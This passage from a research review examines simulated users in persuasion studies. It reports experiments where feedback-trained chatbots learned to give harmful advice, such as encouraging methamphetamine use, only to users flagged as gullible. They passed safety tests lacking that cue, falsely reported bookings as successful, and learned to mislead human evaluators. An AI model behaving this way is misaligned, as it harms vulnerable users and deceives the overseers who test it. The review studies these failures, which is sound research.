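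The model playing the user received a separate instruction about what the user wanted from the chatbot. If the problem was overspending, a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while an independent one wanted to be told not to.

The simulated user therefore never changes its mind. The notes describe someone who is easily convinced, but the ratings follow a fixed wish for approval. A person who really was easily convinced might be talked out of gambling just as easily, and thank the chatbot for it. Williams and colleagues make a related distinction when they call the behaviour gaming rather than tampering, because the chatbot exploits the way users already rate without changing it.

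Only the advice environment depends directly on persuasion. There, a model given another prompt estimates whether the user will go ahead with the action after reading the chatbot's reply, and the user's later ratings depend on what they did. If simulated users give in more easily than people, this environment exaggerates how well the chatbot's tactics work. In the therapy and politics environments, it matters more whether the ratings are realistic.

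The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and to respond appropriately to the rest, even when only 2% of users were gameable. The researchers also tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, whose notes differed only in his character traits. The model told the version described as dependent to take a small hit to get through the week, and suggested exercise or meditation to the other. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

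### When the notes do not mention gullibility

The notes on gullibility almost directly identify which users the chatbot could target, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with other cues. Half of the users in these runs were gameable.

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear signs in the opening message, no notes | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |
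| Faint signs in the opening message, no notes | It struggled to tell users apart with one reply, but not with two |
| Nothing in the opening message, only later replies | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with independent users |
| Favourite colour in the notes (red or blue) | It learned faster than with the original notes |

The colour result shows that the chatbot doesn't need to understand vulnerability, because it can use any feature that correlates with the ratings. The researchers suggest that the original notes slowed learning because a safety-trained model is more careful with users described as gullible.

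These runs do not show what happens when gameable users are both rare and hard to recognise. Suppose a harmful reply gains $g$ rating points with a gameable user and loses $l$ points with an independent one. A share $\pi$ of users are gameable, and some cue is $L$ times as common among them as among the others. After seeing the cue, the chatbot can expect a harmful reply to raise its rating if

$$L \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} > \frac{l}{g}$$

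If the gain and the loss are equal and half of users are gameable, even a slight cue is enough. If 2% are gameable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes on gullibility easily meet this threshold, because Claude wrote them only for gameable users. The chatbot that had to rely on later replies gave harmful responses only 3.75 times as often to gameable users as to others. At the same rates, with 20 gameable users in a thousand, there would be 15 harmful conversations with them and 196 with everyone else, so the average rating would fall. Training would presumably make such a chatbot more cautious. The researchers also expect the proportions to depend on how many users are gameable.

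### Tests that miss the problem, and partial fixes

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even chatbots trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. Those trained with 2% gameable users in the therapy environment showed no difference from before training.

The safety tests contain nothing that marks a user as gullible, so a chatbot that behaves badly only with gullible users would behave well during them. A short list of traits, without the rest of the notes, was enough to make the trained model recommend methamphetamine to someone who had never tried it. Developers could therefore rerun their tests with such traits added. That would probably expose a chatbot that had learned to behave badly with gullible users, but not one that had learned to do so with users who have some unrelated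 trait, such as liking red.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether seven safety benchmarks could identify risky models beforehand. They trained 11 open models on mixtures of gameable and independent users and compared the resulting harm with the models' benchmark scores. Most benchmarks predicted little, but in the advice environment, models that scored higher on resistance to sycophancy were much less harmful (a correlation of −0.87). In that study, the chatbot had to infer from the user's tone whether they wanted approval, and a sycophantic model is presumably good at that.

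Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. The researchers first added standard safety data to the therapy training, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would think the problem was under control.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every environment. In the therapy and politics environments, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking environment, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all. In an example from Carroll (2024),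 *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, the chatbot tells a user who wants film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, since the incentive for harmful behaviour remains after each fix.

The subtitle result depends more on the users being simulated than the lying result does. A customer who cannot see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear that it succeeded, whatever their personality. But someone who asks for tickets and hears doubts about subtitles may well be annoyed. The simulated customers apparently were not annoyed enough to lower their ratings, which fits the earlier evidence that simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. Training on real customers' ratings might stop this tactic but lead to another.

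### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues argue that the experiment matters even though its users are not realistic. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some real users give good ratings to harmful replies.
2. A chatbot can recognise these users from context.
3. Training on ratings rewards treating them differently.
4. So a chatbot trained on user feedback can learn to target them.

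There is some evidence from real people for the claim about ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude. It looks at conversations that could disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or encouraging actions they would not otherwise choose. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general, and this held across subject areas.

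But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Training depends on that comparison. If someone who was grateful for bad advice would have been equally grateful for good advice, their rating doesn't train the chatbot to favor bad advice.

A chatbot already in wide use has also changed after training on real ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's follow-up statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's changes weakened the company's main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy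 in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This episode is the closest real-world parallel to the experiment, but it was not a controlled test, and several parts of the training changed at once. OpenAI describes a general shift in the model's manner and doesn't report whether some users received worse advice than others. The episode supports the claim that real feedback can reward flattery, but it doesn't show whether such feedback leads to targeting.

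### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

In concurrent research, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot better at fooling people. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the chatbot to score well with it. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to judge an answer about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, and could write and run their own tests.

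The training barely improved the answers or the programs, but evaluators approved them 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

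The simulated evaluator in the programming task has a better basis than most simulated users because it copies a weakness observed in real people. Before training, the researchers watched how evaluators checked programs and found that they wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The model trained to exploit this weakness then fooled real people.

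The passage results are in doubt because of problems in the paper's code, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). Carroll also worked on the experiment with gameable users. The three found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. Because of this, and because the reward models never saw the passage at all, the model could learn only to sound right.

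The reviewers repaired one of the two passage set-ups and switched to a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the cuts back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

In a reply printed with the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team says that common training software also shortens long texts, and that a reward model that isn't shown the passage imitates a person with no time to read it.

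The reviewers did not repeat the human study, and their criticism does not invalidate its finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, even though they had the passages. The bugs make it less clear how often ordinary training would produce a model that is convincing but wrong. The code for the programming task also cut about a third of the problems short, but the reviewers would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore more reliable, though it comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

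Wen's evaluators were careful people with too little time, not a vulnerable minority. The model knew nothing about them individually, so it could learn only tricks that worked on most of them. Williams and colleagues cite the study as support for their own and suggest that it gives a conservative estimate of what user feedback could do. In light of Carroll's later review, the study supports theirs less strongly than it seemed to in 2024.

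### Recognising people and rewarding harm

No study described here tests whether a chatbot could pick out real gameable users. The simulated ones were probably easier to recognise than people would be, because a single model wrote all the messages and notes and was instructed to imply one type of user or the other. Studies described earlier found that short profiles are of little use for predicting how a person will react to arguments. But a chatbot with a long memory of someone has more information, and it needs to know only what they like to hear, which people often reveal, for example by asking whether one more cigarette would really be so bad.

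Researchers don't need realistic users to study whether training rewards a chatbot for treating users differently. If two groups rate the same reply differently and the chatbot can tell them apart, it gets more reward by giving each group the replies that group likes. Realistic users are needed to measure how much more reward it gets, which depends on whether a safe reply can please the gameable users nearly as well as an unsafe one.

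Eshuijs and colleagues found that it often could. In their therapy environment, some models earned high ratings from gameable users by giving harmful replies, and others by giving much safer ones. Asking the user a question raised the rating in both the therapy and advice environments. These ratings are not very reliable, however, because a second language model that rated the same replies agreed poorly with the first. Training against another simulated user might have rewarded different habits, just as the rankings of persuaders changed with the simulator.

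Their results also show that targeting is not inevitable. They trained on half gameable and half independent users, as in some of the earlier runs, but with a different method, GRPO. GRPO compares five replies to the same message, whereas the KTO procedure picked the best ten conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to be reinforced under KTO. They measured harm as the difference between how harmfully a model treated gameable and independent users.

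| Environment | How the model could recognise a gameable user | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Notes that describe the user as easily influenced | −0.84 |
| Advice | A tone that seeks approval | +0.81 |
| Politics | Signs of firmly held views | +0.72 |

Larger models did less harm when the prompt made them therapists and told them the user was vulnerable, and more harm when they had to work out what the user wanted. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice environment step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. The results came close to those in the therapy environment only after they also added notes on vulnerability and removed the differences in tone. These results fit the earlier finding that the chatbot learned faster from a favourite colour than from a note about gullibility.

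Safety training, more than size, seems to explain why the larger therapist models did less harm. Two models with seven billion parameters and no instruction training did about as much harm as the smallest chatbots. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern continues in much larger ones.

There is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn to target some simulated users, because one example is enough to prove that the incentive exists and that ordinary training can find a strategy to exploit it. Measuring how many people would reward harmful replies, and by how much, requires ratings from real people. A developer could start by showing consenting users two replies to the same low-stakes question, one honest and one flattering, and recording who prefers the flattery and whether anything in their earlier conversations predicted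 it. That would estimate $\pi$, $L$, $g$ and $l$ in the formula above without training a harmful chatbot.

### Simulated victims of fraud

Vulnerable types are also common in security research, where realism matters much more because the questions are often about the victims themselves. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) simulated social engineering, in which an attacker wins someone's trust to get confidential information. One model posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency, and another played a victim whose prompt described a Big Five personality trait. The study generated 1,350 conversations, 900 of them with a malicious attacker. Two people and GPT-4o-mini graded how far each attack had succeeded, and largely agreed (kappa of 0.80).

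Attacks succeeded most with highly agreeable and highly conscientious victims. The researchers compared this with earlier studies of people and concluded that the simulation captures known weaknesses. But phishing studies they cite elsewhere in the paper link vulnerability to low conscientiousness, on the grounds that careless people are less guarded online. To explain the opposite result, they cite research on people who follow rules and so obey someone who sounds official. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the literature can explain either result, agreement with it is hardly a test of the simulation. The result for agreeable victims is also weak evidence because a model can simply act out the trait, as with the agreeable personas described earlier.

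Kumarage and colleagues also note that their simulated victims have no particular level of digital literacy, impulsiveness or stress, and that the model may simply be sycophantic. They built a detector that receives the victim's personality along with the conversation. It identified attacks correctly 81% of the time, compared with 68% for the best alternative, but it was tested on the same simulated victims and given their exact personalities.

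Comparing the simulated victims directly with people would not be difficult. People could fill in a personality questionnaire and then play the victim in the same conversations, with invented bank details or patents to protect. They might guard an invented secret less carefully than a real one, but the results would show whether agreeable or conscientious people give in more often than others, and whether the difference is as large as among the simulated victims.

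## Methods for making simulated users resist influence realistically

Unrealistic simulated users are acceptable for testing whether training can reward manipulation, but most other uses need simulated users that change their minds about as often and as much as people do. Researchers have tried five ways to make simulated users less easily swayed: instructing the model to be stubborn or open-minded, writing down why a character resists, storing the belief outside the model and updating it by a rule, telling the model what else the person believes, and training it on records of real people. Most of these make simulated users harder to persuade, but realistic users would also need to respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, as people do.

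### Why resistance alone is the wrong target

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong argument moves people 10 points on a 100-point scale and a weak one moves them 2. An ordinary prompted simulator moves 20 points for the strong argument and 18 for the weak one. A developer notices that it moves too much and tells it to be stubborn. It then moves 3 and 2 points.

| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Difference | Average error |
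|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 2 | 8 | |
| Default simulator | 20 | 18 | 2 | 13 |
| Stubborn simulator | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Default simulator, every change halved | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Simulator that never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The stubborn simulator no longer over-updates, and its average error is about a quarter of what it was. But it hardly distinguishes the two arguments, so a developer using it to compare persuaders would learn even less than before. Halving every change has the same drawback. It matches the human response to the strong argument exactly, but makes the weak argument look almost as persuasive.

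In this example, the developer could recover the human figures by multiplying the default simulator's changes by 4 and subtracting 70. This correction would also multiply the simulator's random errors by 4, and it would probably fail on another topic.

Training may also make a model resist good arguments. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini kept nearly all its correct answers after training, and that the same training raised the share Mistral 7B kept from 35.7% to 79.3%. They did not test whether either model would still respond to a good argument.

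### Telling the model how open-minded to be

The cheapest remedy is an instruction, like the confirmation-bias prompts in the group simulations described earlier. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave each agent a belief box, a part of the prompt that lists the agent's beliefs and rates the strength of each from 1 to 5. They also told each agent how open-minded to be, on five levels. They describe belief change with a simple equation:

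$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

Here $v$ is the strength of the belief, $a$ is the force of the argument and $\lambda$ is the agent's open-mindedness, between 0 and 1. The prompt asked the model to estimate its own new belief strength after reading the debate, rather than having the program calculate it. If a model followed the equation, a lower $\lambda$ would shrink its response to strong and weak arguments in the same proportion, like the halved simulator in the table.

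The researchers tested the instruction on 46 disputes about professional ethics, each with a winning and a losing argument. Agents instructed to be more open-minded changed their minds more often, whether they held the losing position and read the winning argument or held the winning position and read the losing one.

The same words also had very different effects on different models. In another test, agents with the highest level of open-mindedness debated up to four opponents. GPT-4o-mini never changed its mind about the ethics disputes against one, two or three opponents, and did so in 0.8% of cases against four. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, changed its mind in 35% of cases with one opponent and 47% with four. In four of the six combinations of model and question set, agents changed their minds less often with the largest group than with a single opponent, although Bilgin and colleagues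 conclude that larger groups exert more influence.

Asking the model about its personality does not solve the problem. On a standard questionnaire, Phi-4 scored as less open-minded than Llama 3.3 at every level, but it changed its mind more often at the two highest levels.

Bilgin and colleagues had no human participants, so nobody knows which level, if any, corresponds to an ordinary person. A developer would have to find out separately for each model, and probably for each topic.

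### Writing down why a person resists

A more detailed instruction can give a reason for resisting. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, the paper on training persuaders mentioned earlier, does this in a simulation called PersuArena. Each simulated persuadee has one of four kinds of resistance, which the persuader has to discover:

- Entrenched belief: the persuadee is very certain and wants evidence.
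- Identity threat: the position is part of how the persuadee sees themselves, so they need a way to change without losing face.
- Autonomy resistance: the persuadee resists pressure however good the argument is, and wants to feel that the choice is theirs.
- Ambivalent avoidance: the persuadee has conflicting motives and puts off deciding.

One persuadee is a senior doctor who helped develop his hospital's method for detecting sepsis and now has to replace it. His profile includes instructions to attack the statistics behind the new method and to become more hostile at any hint that the change is administrative. The hospital's accreditation body has already objected to the old method, and the hospital could lose its status as a top-level trauma centre. This is the hospital's strongest real argument, but it is also the one most likely to make him resist because it is administrative.

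The persuadee also follows a fixed list of checks after each message. It ends the conversation if the last two messages brought nothing new. It rejects requests that go against its values, and it accepts only when the persuader has dealt with every real concern with more than vague promises. These rules are meant to make the persuadee respond differently to strong and weak arguments, since a persuader that only repeats itself should fail. But the persuadee can't check facts, so an invented statistic might count as evidence.

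The profiles do not control behaviour reliably. The researchers ran their best persuader against three different models playing the same 60 persuadees. The table shows how often each kind of persuadee fully accepted the request.

| Kind of resistance | Scenarios | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | 24 | 58% | 75% | 50% |
| Identity threat | 20 | 65% | 80% | 30% |
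| Autonomy resistance | 8 | 38% | 75% | 63% |
| Ambivalent avoidance | 8 | 13% | 63% | 50% |

Identity threat was the hardest kind to overcome when Haiku played the persuadee and the easiest when either of the other models did. The last two rows cover only eight scenarios each, so their exact percentages are unreliable, but the identity-threat gap between Haiku and GPT-5.6 Luna is too large to be easily explained by chance.

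*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* supports its claim to realism by showing that its simulated persuadees sometimes become less receptive during a conversation. For every persuader, at least 15% of messages lowered a score based on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the persuadee felt more open than before. People's views also go back and forth, but this result does not show that the persuadees' views do so at the same points. The score was close to its maximum or minimum in 83% of readings, so persuadees mostly jumped from a firm no to a firm yes. The persuadees' profiles come from psychological theory, and the researchers did not compare the persuadees with people. They say the simulation is for training persuaders under controlled conditions and don't claim that it matches people.

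### Keeping the belief outside the model

The remedies so far leave the model to decide how far it moves. The Bayesian-network persuadee described earlier takes that decision away by storing its beliefs as numbers, and two simpler systems do the same. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, one language model writes what an agent says and another reads each message and gives it a score $e$ from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports one side. The agent's belief $b$ then changes as follows:

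$$b' = b + \eta\,(e - b) + \rho\,(b_0 - b)$$

The first bracket pulls the belief towards the message, and the second pulls it back towards its starting point, $b_0$. Both weights depend on a stubbornness setting, $\kappa$, which acts like a number of earlier observations that each new message is weighed against.

Suppose an agent starts at 0.50 and receives messages that all score 1. With the paper's other settings, an agent with $\kappa = 2$ rises to 0.67 after one message and can never exceed 0.81, while an agent with $\kappa = 16$ rises to 0.53 and can never exceed 0.59. The pull towards the starting point creates these limits and lets a belief drift part of the way back if later messages are weaker, as some people's beliefs did in the PersuasionTrace conversations.

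The researchers checked the system against classic theory, using 20 agents and an invented policy question. Agents with a higher $\kappa$ behaved more stubbornly, even after their beliefs had been converted to written text and back. When some agents were stubborn and others were not, their final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen model. These results show that the system works as intended, but the researchers say that its simulations are not predictions of human opinion change. The system's rule also cannot produce minority tipping, which has been observed in experiments with people.

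The larger problem for persuasion is that $e$ measures which side a message takes and how firmly, not how good its reasons are. A confident assertion could score as high as a well-supported argument. Raising $\kappa$ would then weaken both, which again produces the stubborn simulator.

An explicit belief also doesn't remove the model's own bias. When no agent was stubborn, the group should have settled at about 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4, but settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. These models shifted the meaning slightly each time they wrote or read a message, and the shifts added up. Because the system records every belief, the researchers could at least see where the bias came from.

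The Belief Engine of Yang and colleagues gives each argument its own strength. It adds up the arguments an agent has heard:

$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i\,\gamma_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and $s_i$ is the argument's strength from 0 to 1. The weight $\gamma_i$ has one value for arguments the agent started with (anchoring) and another for those it heard later (uptake). The program converts the total, $L$, into a stance between −1 and 1.

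For example, someone might start at 0.64, roughly "probably agree", and hear one opposing argument. With an uptake of 1, an argument of strength 0.8 lowers the stance by 0.21 and one of strength 0.2 lowers it by 0.06. With an uptake of 0.3, the changes are 0.07 and 0.02. Uptake controls how easily the person moves, while the strength scores keep the stronger argument three to four times as effective as the weaker one. These scores come from a small model trained on people's ratings of argument quality, which may not match how persuasive the arguments are.

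Yang and colleagues replayed human discussions from *DEBATE*, giving the system each participant's actual starting opinion and the messages that person had received. They chose the settings on some participants, tested them on others, and compared the results with a baseline that predicts no change. The system was most accurate for people who moved in the direction of the arguments they had read. But nobody can identify those people until the discussion is over, and across all participants the improvement over the baseline was modest. The test also left out participants' own messages, though people can talk themselves into a view, as those who explained the firefighter data apparently did.

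### Starting from what else the person believes

A person often resists an argument because of something else they believe. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can predict someone's opinions better from one related opinion than from their demographics. The researchers used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from −3 (certainly false) to 3 (certainly true), with no zero. They used factor analysis to sort the statements into nine groups with correlated ratings, such as beliefs about ghosts or partisan questions. They then gave the model a person's rating of one statement and had it predict that person's ratings of the others in the group. The table shows the average error.

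| Model | Demographics only | Plus an opinion from another group | Plus an opinion from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

One related opinion reduced the error by 13 to 21%, while an unrelated one did not help. Most of the gain came from beliefs about the supernatural. GPT-3.5's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 on the ghost statements, but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on the partisan ones. A related opinion would therefore help least in simulations of political persuasion, though newer models may differ.

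Chuang and colleagues compared the models with real people, but only on fixed opinions. Nobody tried to change anyone's mind, so the study shows that related beliefs help a model guess a person's stance, but not whether they help it predict how that person will react to persuasion. If the aim is only to find the starting stance, asking for it directly is better. Related beliefs could still give a simulated user reasons to accept some arguments and reject others. The network persuadee works this way, but language models wrote its beliefs and the links between them. A network estimated from people's answers would be a better basis.

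A person's own history is another possible source of resistance. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, the stances of agents given the Reddit-based profiles described earlier developed more like those of the real users. The distance between the simulated and real distributions was 0.165, compared with 0.259 for a baseline (0 means identical). However, if the researchers measured how mixed a user's stances were over the same period they were trying to reproduce, the profiles already contained part of the result.

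### Training on people's own words

The last kind of remedy is to simulate users with a model trained for that role instead of an assistant prompted to play it. In the test described earlier, where an assistant tries to change the subject, the trained user models that Naous and colleagues studied kept to their question in 94 to 98% of cases, compared with 55 to 89% for assistants prompted to play users. Naous and colleagues suspect that sycophancy makes the prompted assistants go along with the change, and argue that a user needs "a certain stubbornness" about what they came for.

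They had no human figure for this test, so 94% may be too high. Suggesting unusual musical instruments to someone who asked who sang a particular song is also a very weak attempt at influence. The test contains no suggestions that a sensible user would accept, such as a website that would have the answer, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

The comparison with real users is stronger for ending a conversation. Naous and colleagues measured how well each model recognised where the real user had stopped. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalises stopping too early or too late, their larger trained model got 64, while the prompted assistants got between 1 and 15. People can also resist persuasion by leaving, so a simulated user that never leaves gives the persuader more chances than a real person would.

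*DEBATE* is the most relevant test, because its training data come from discussions in which researchers measured people's opinions before and after. The participants were 2,788 Americans, who discussed 107 topics in groups of four, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, then chatted with each of the other three in turn, posting a short public message before each chat, and finally rated the statement again in private. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write each person's next message, given their demographics, starting opinion and everything they had seen. They then simulated whole discussions among groups that were not in the training data.

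| | People | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of public opinions | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Change in the spread of private opinions | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Distance from people's pattern of public movement | 0 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Distance from people's pattern of private movement | 0 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

The first two rows show how much opinions within a group converged. The last two compare how often people and models moved from each position to every other. Training also helped on topics that were not in the training data, and with two other small models. In one example, a participant distrusted mainstream news throughout. The untrained model playing this participant announced "a change of heart" and ended at the opposite extreme, while the trained one kept the participant's view.

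The trained model still moved towards the people it talked to, but less strongly than before and closer to the human rate. This is some evidence that training did not simply teach it to keep its opinion, as many people do. But the researchers measured how it responded to a partner's position and did not vary the quality of the arguments, so a model that moved slightly towards whatever anyone said would give the same result. *DEBATE* also reports that the trained models still differ from people in how individual opinions change.

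Training also has practical drawbacks. In the customer-service study described earlier, models trained to imitate users had trouble following role instructions, so it may be hard to make them play a specific character. Although *DEBATE* is large for a study of this kind, it covers short discussions between strangers who were not trying to win. A model trained on it could react unrealistically to a skilled persuader or a flattering chatbot.

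### Checking a simulator against people

No study of these remedies has compared how simulated and real people respond to strong and weak arguments. A developer could make this comparison with the following procedure, using a few claims similar to those in the intended use.

1. Ask people for their stance on each claim and give the simulator the same starting stance. Otherwise, errors in guessing the stance will mix with errors in the reaction.
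2. Assign people at random to a strong case for the claim, a strong case against it, a persuader that only repeats that the claim is true or that it is false, or a neutral conversation. Run a simulated copy of each person through the same condition. Fixed messages make the comparison cleaner, because a persuader that adapts will say different things to a person and to their copy.
3. Compare the share who did not move. The neutral group shows how much ratings wobble without persuasion, so count anyone who moves less than that as unmoved. Repeat the comparison with a second threshold, since the choice of threshold can reverse the verdict.
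4. Subtract the average movement after the weak case from the movement after the strong one, and compare the result with people's. In the invented example, this gives 8 points for people and 1 for the stubborn simulator.
5. Compare the two sides of each claim separately. If the simulator moves much further in one direction and people do not, it probably has a model anchor.
6. Adjust the prompt, the stubbornness setting or the training on some people and claims, and report results only for others. A setting such as $\kappa$ can match one average on almost any data set, so a match on the same data proves little.
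7. Report each score alongside a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is a simulator that never changes its mind.

The noise ceiling, the upper reference point, is difficult to estimate for belief change. Park and colleagues could ask people the same survey questions twice, but a person can hear an argument for the first time only once. For group results, such as the share of people who didn't change their minds, the developer can randomly split people into two halves and measure how closely the halves agree. For individuals, Moore and colleagues used another person with similar starting beliefs as the reference, though a good simulator can do slightly better than that.

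The number of people needed depends on what the developer wants to show. If individual changes vary as much as they did in the conspiracy experiments, about 110 people per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between strong and weak arguments. Showing that a simulator reproduces that difference to within 3 points would take about 840 per condition, even if the simulator were exactly right. A developer with a small budget could start with strong and weak arguments on one side of a single claim. About 220 people would be enough to detect a simulator that responds to both in nearly the same way.
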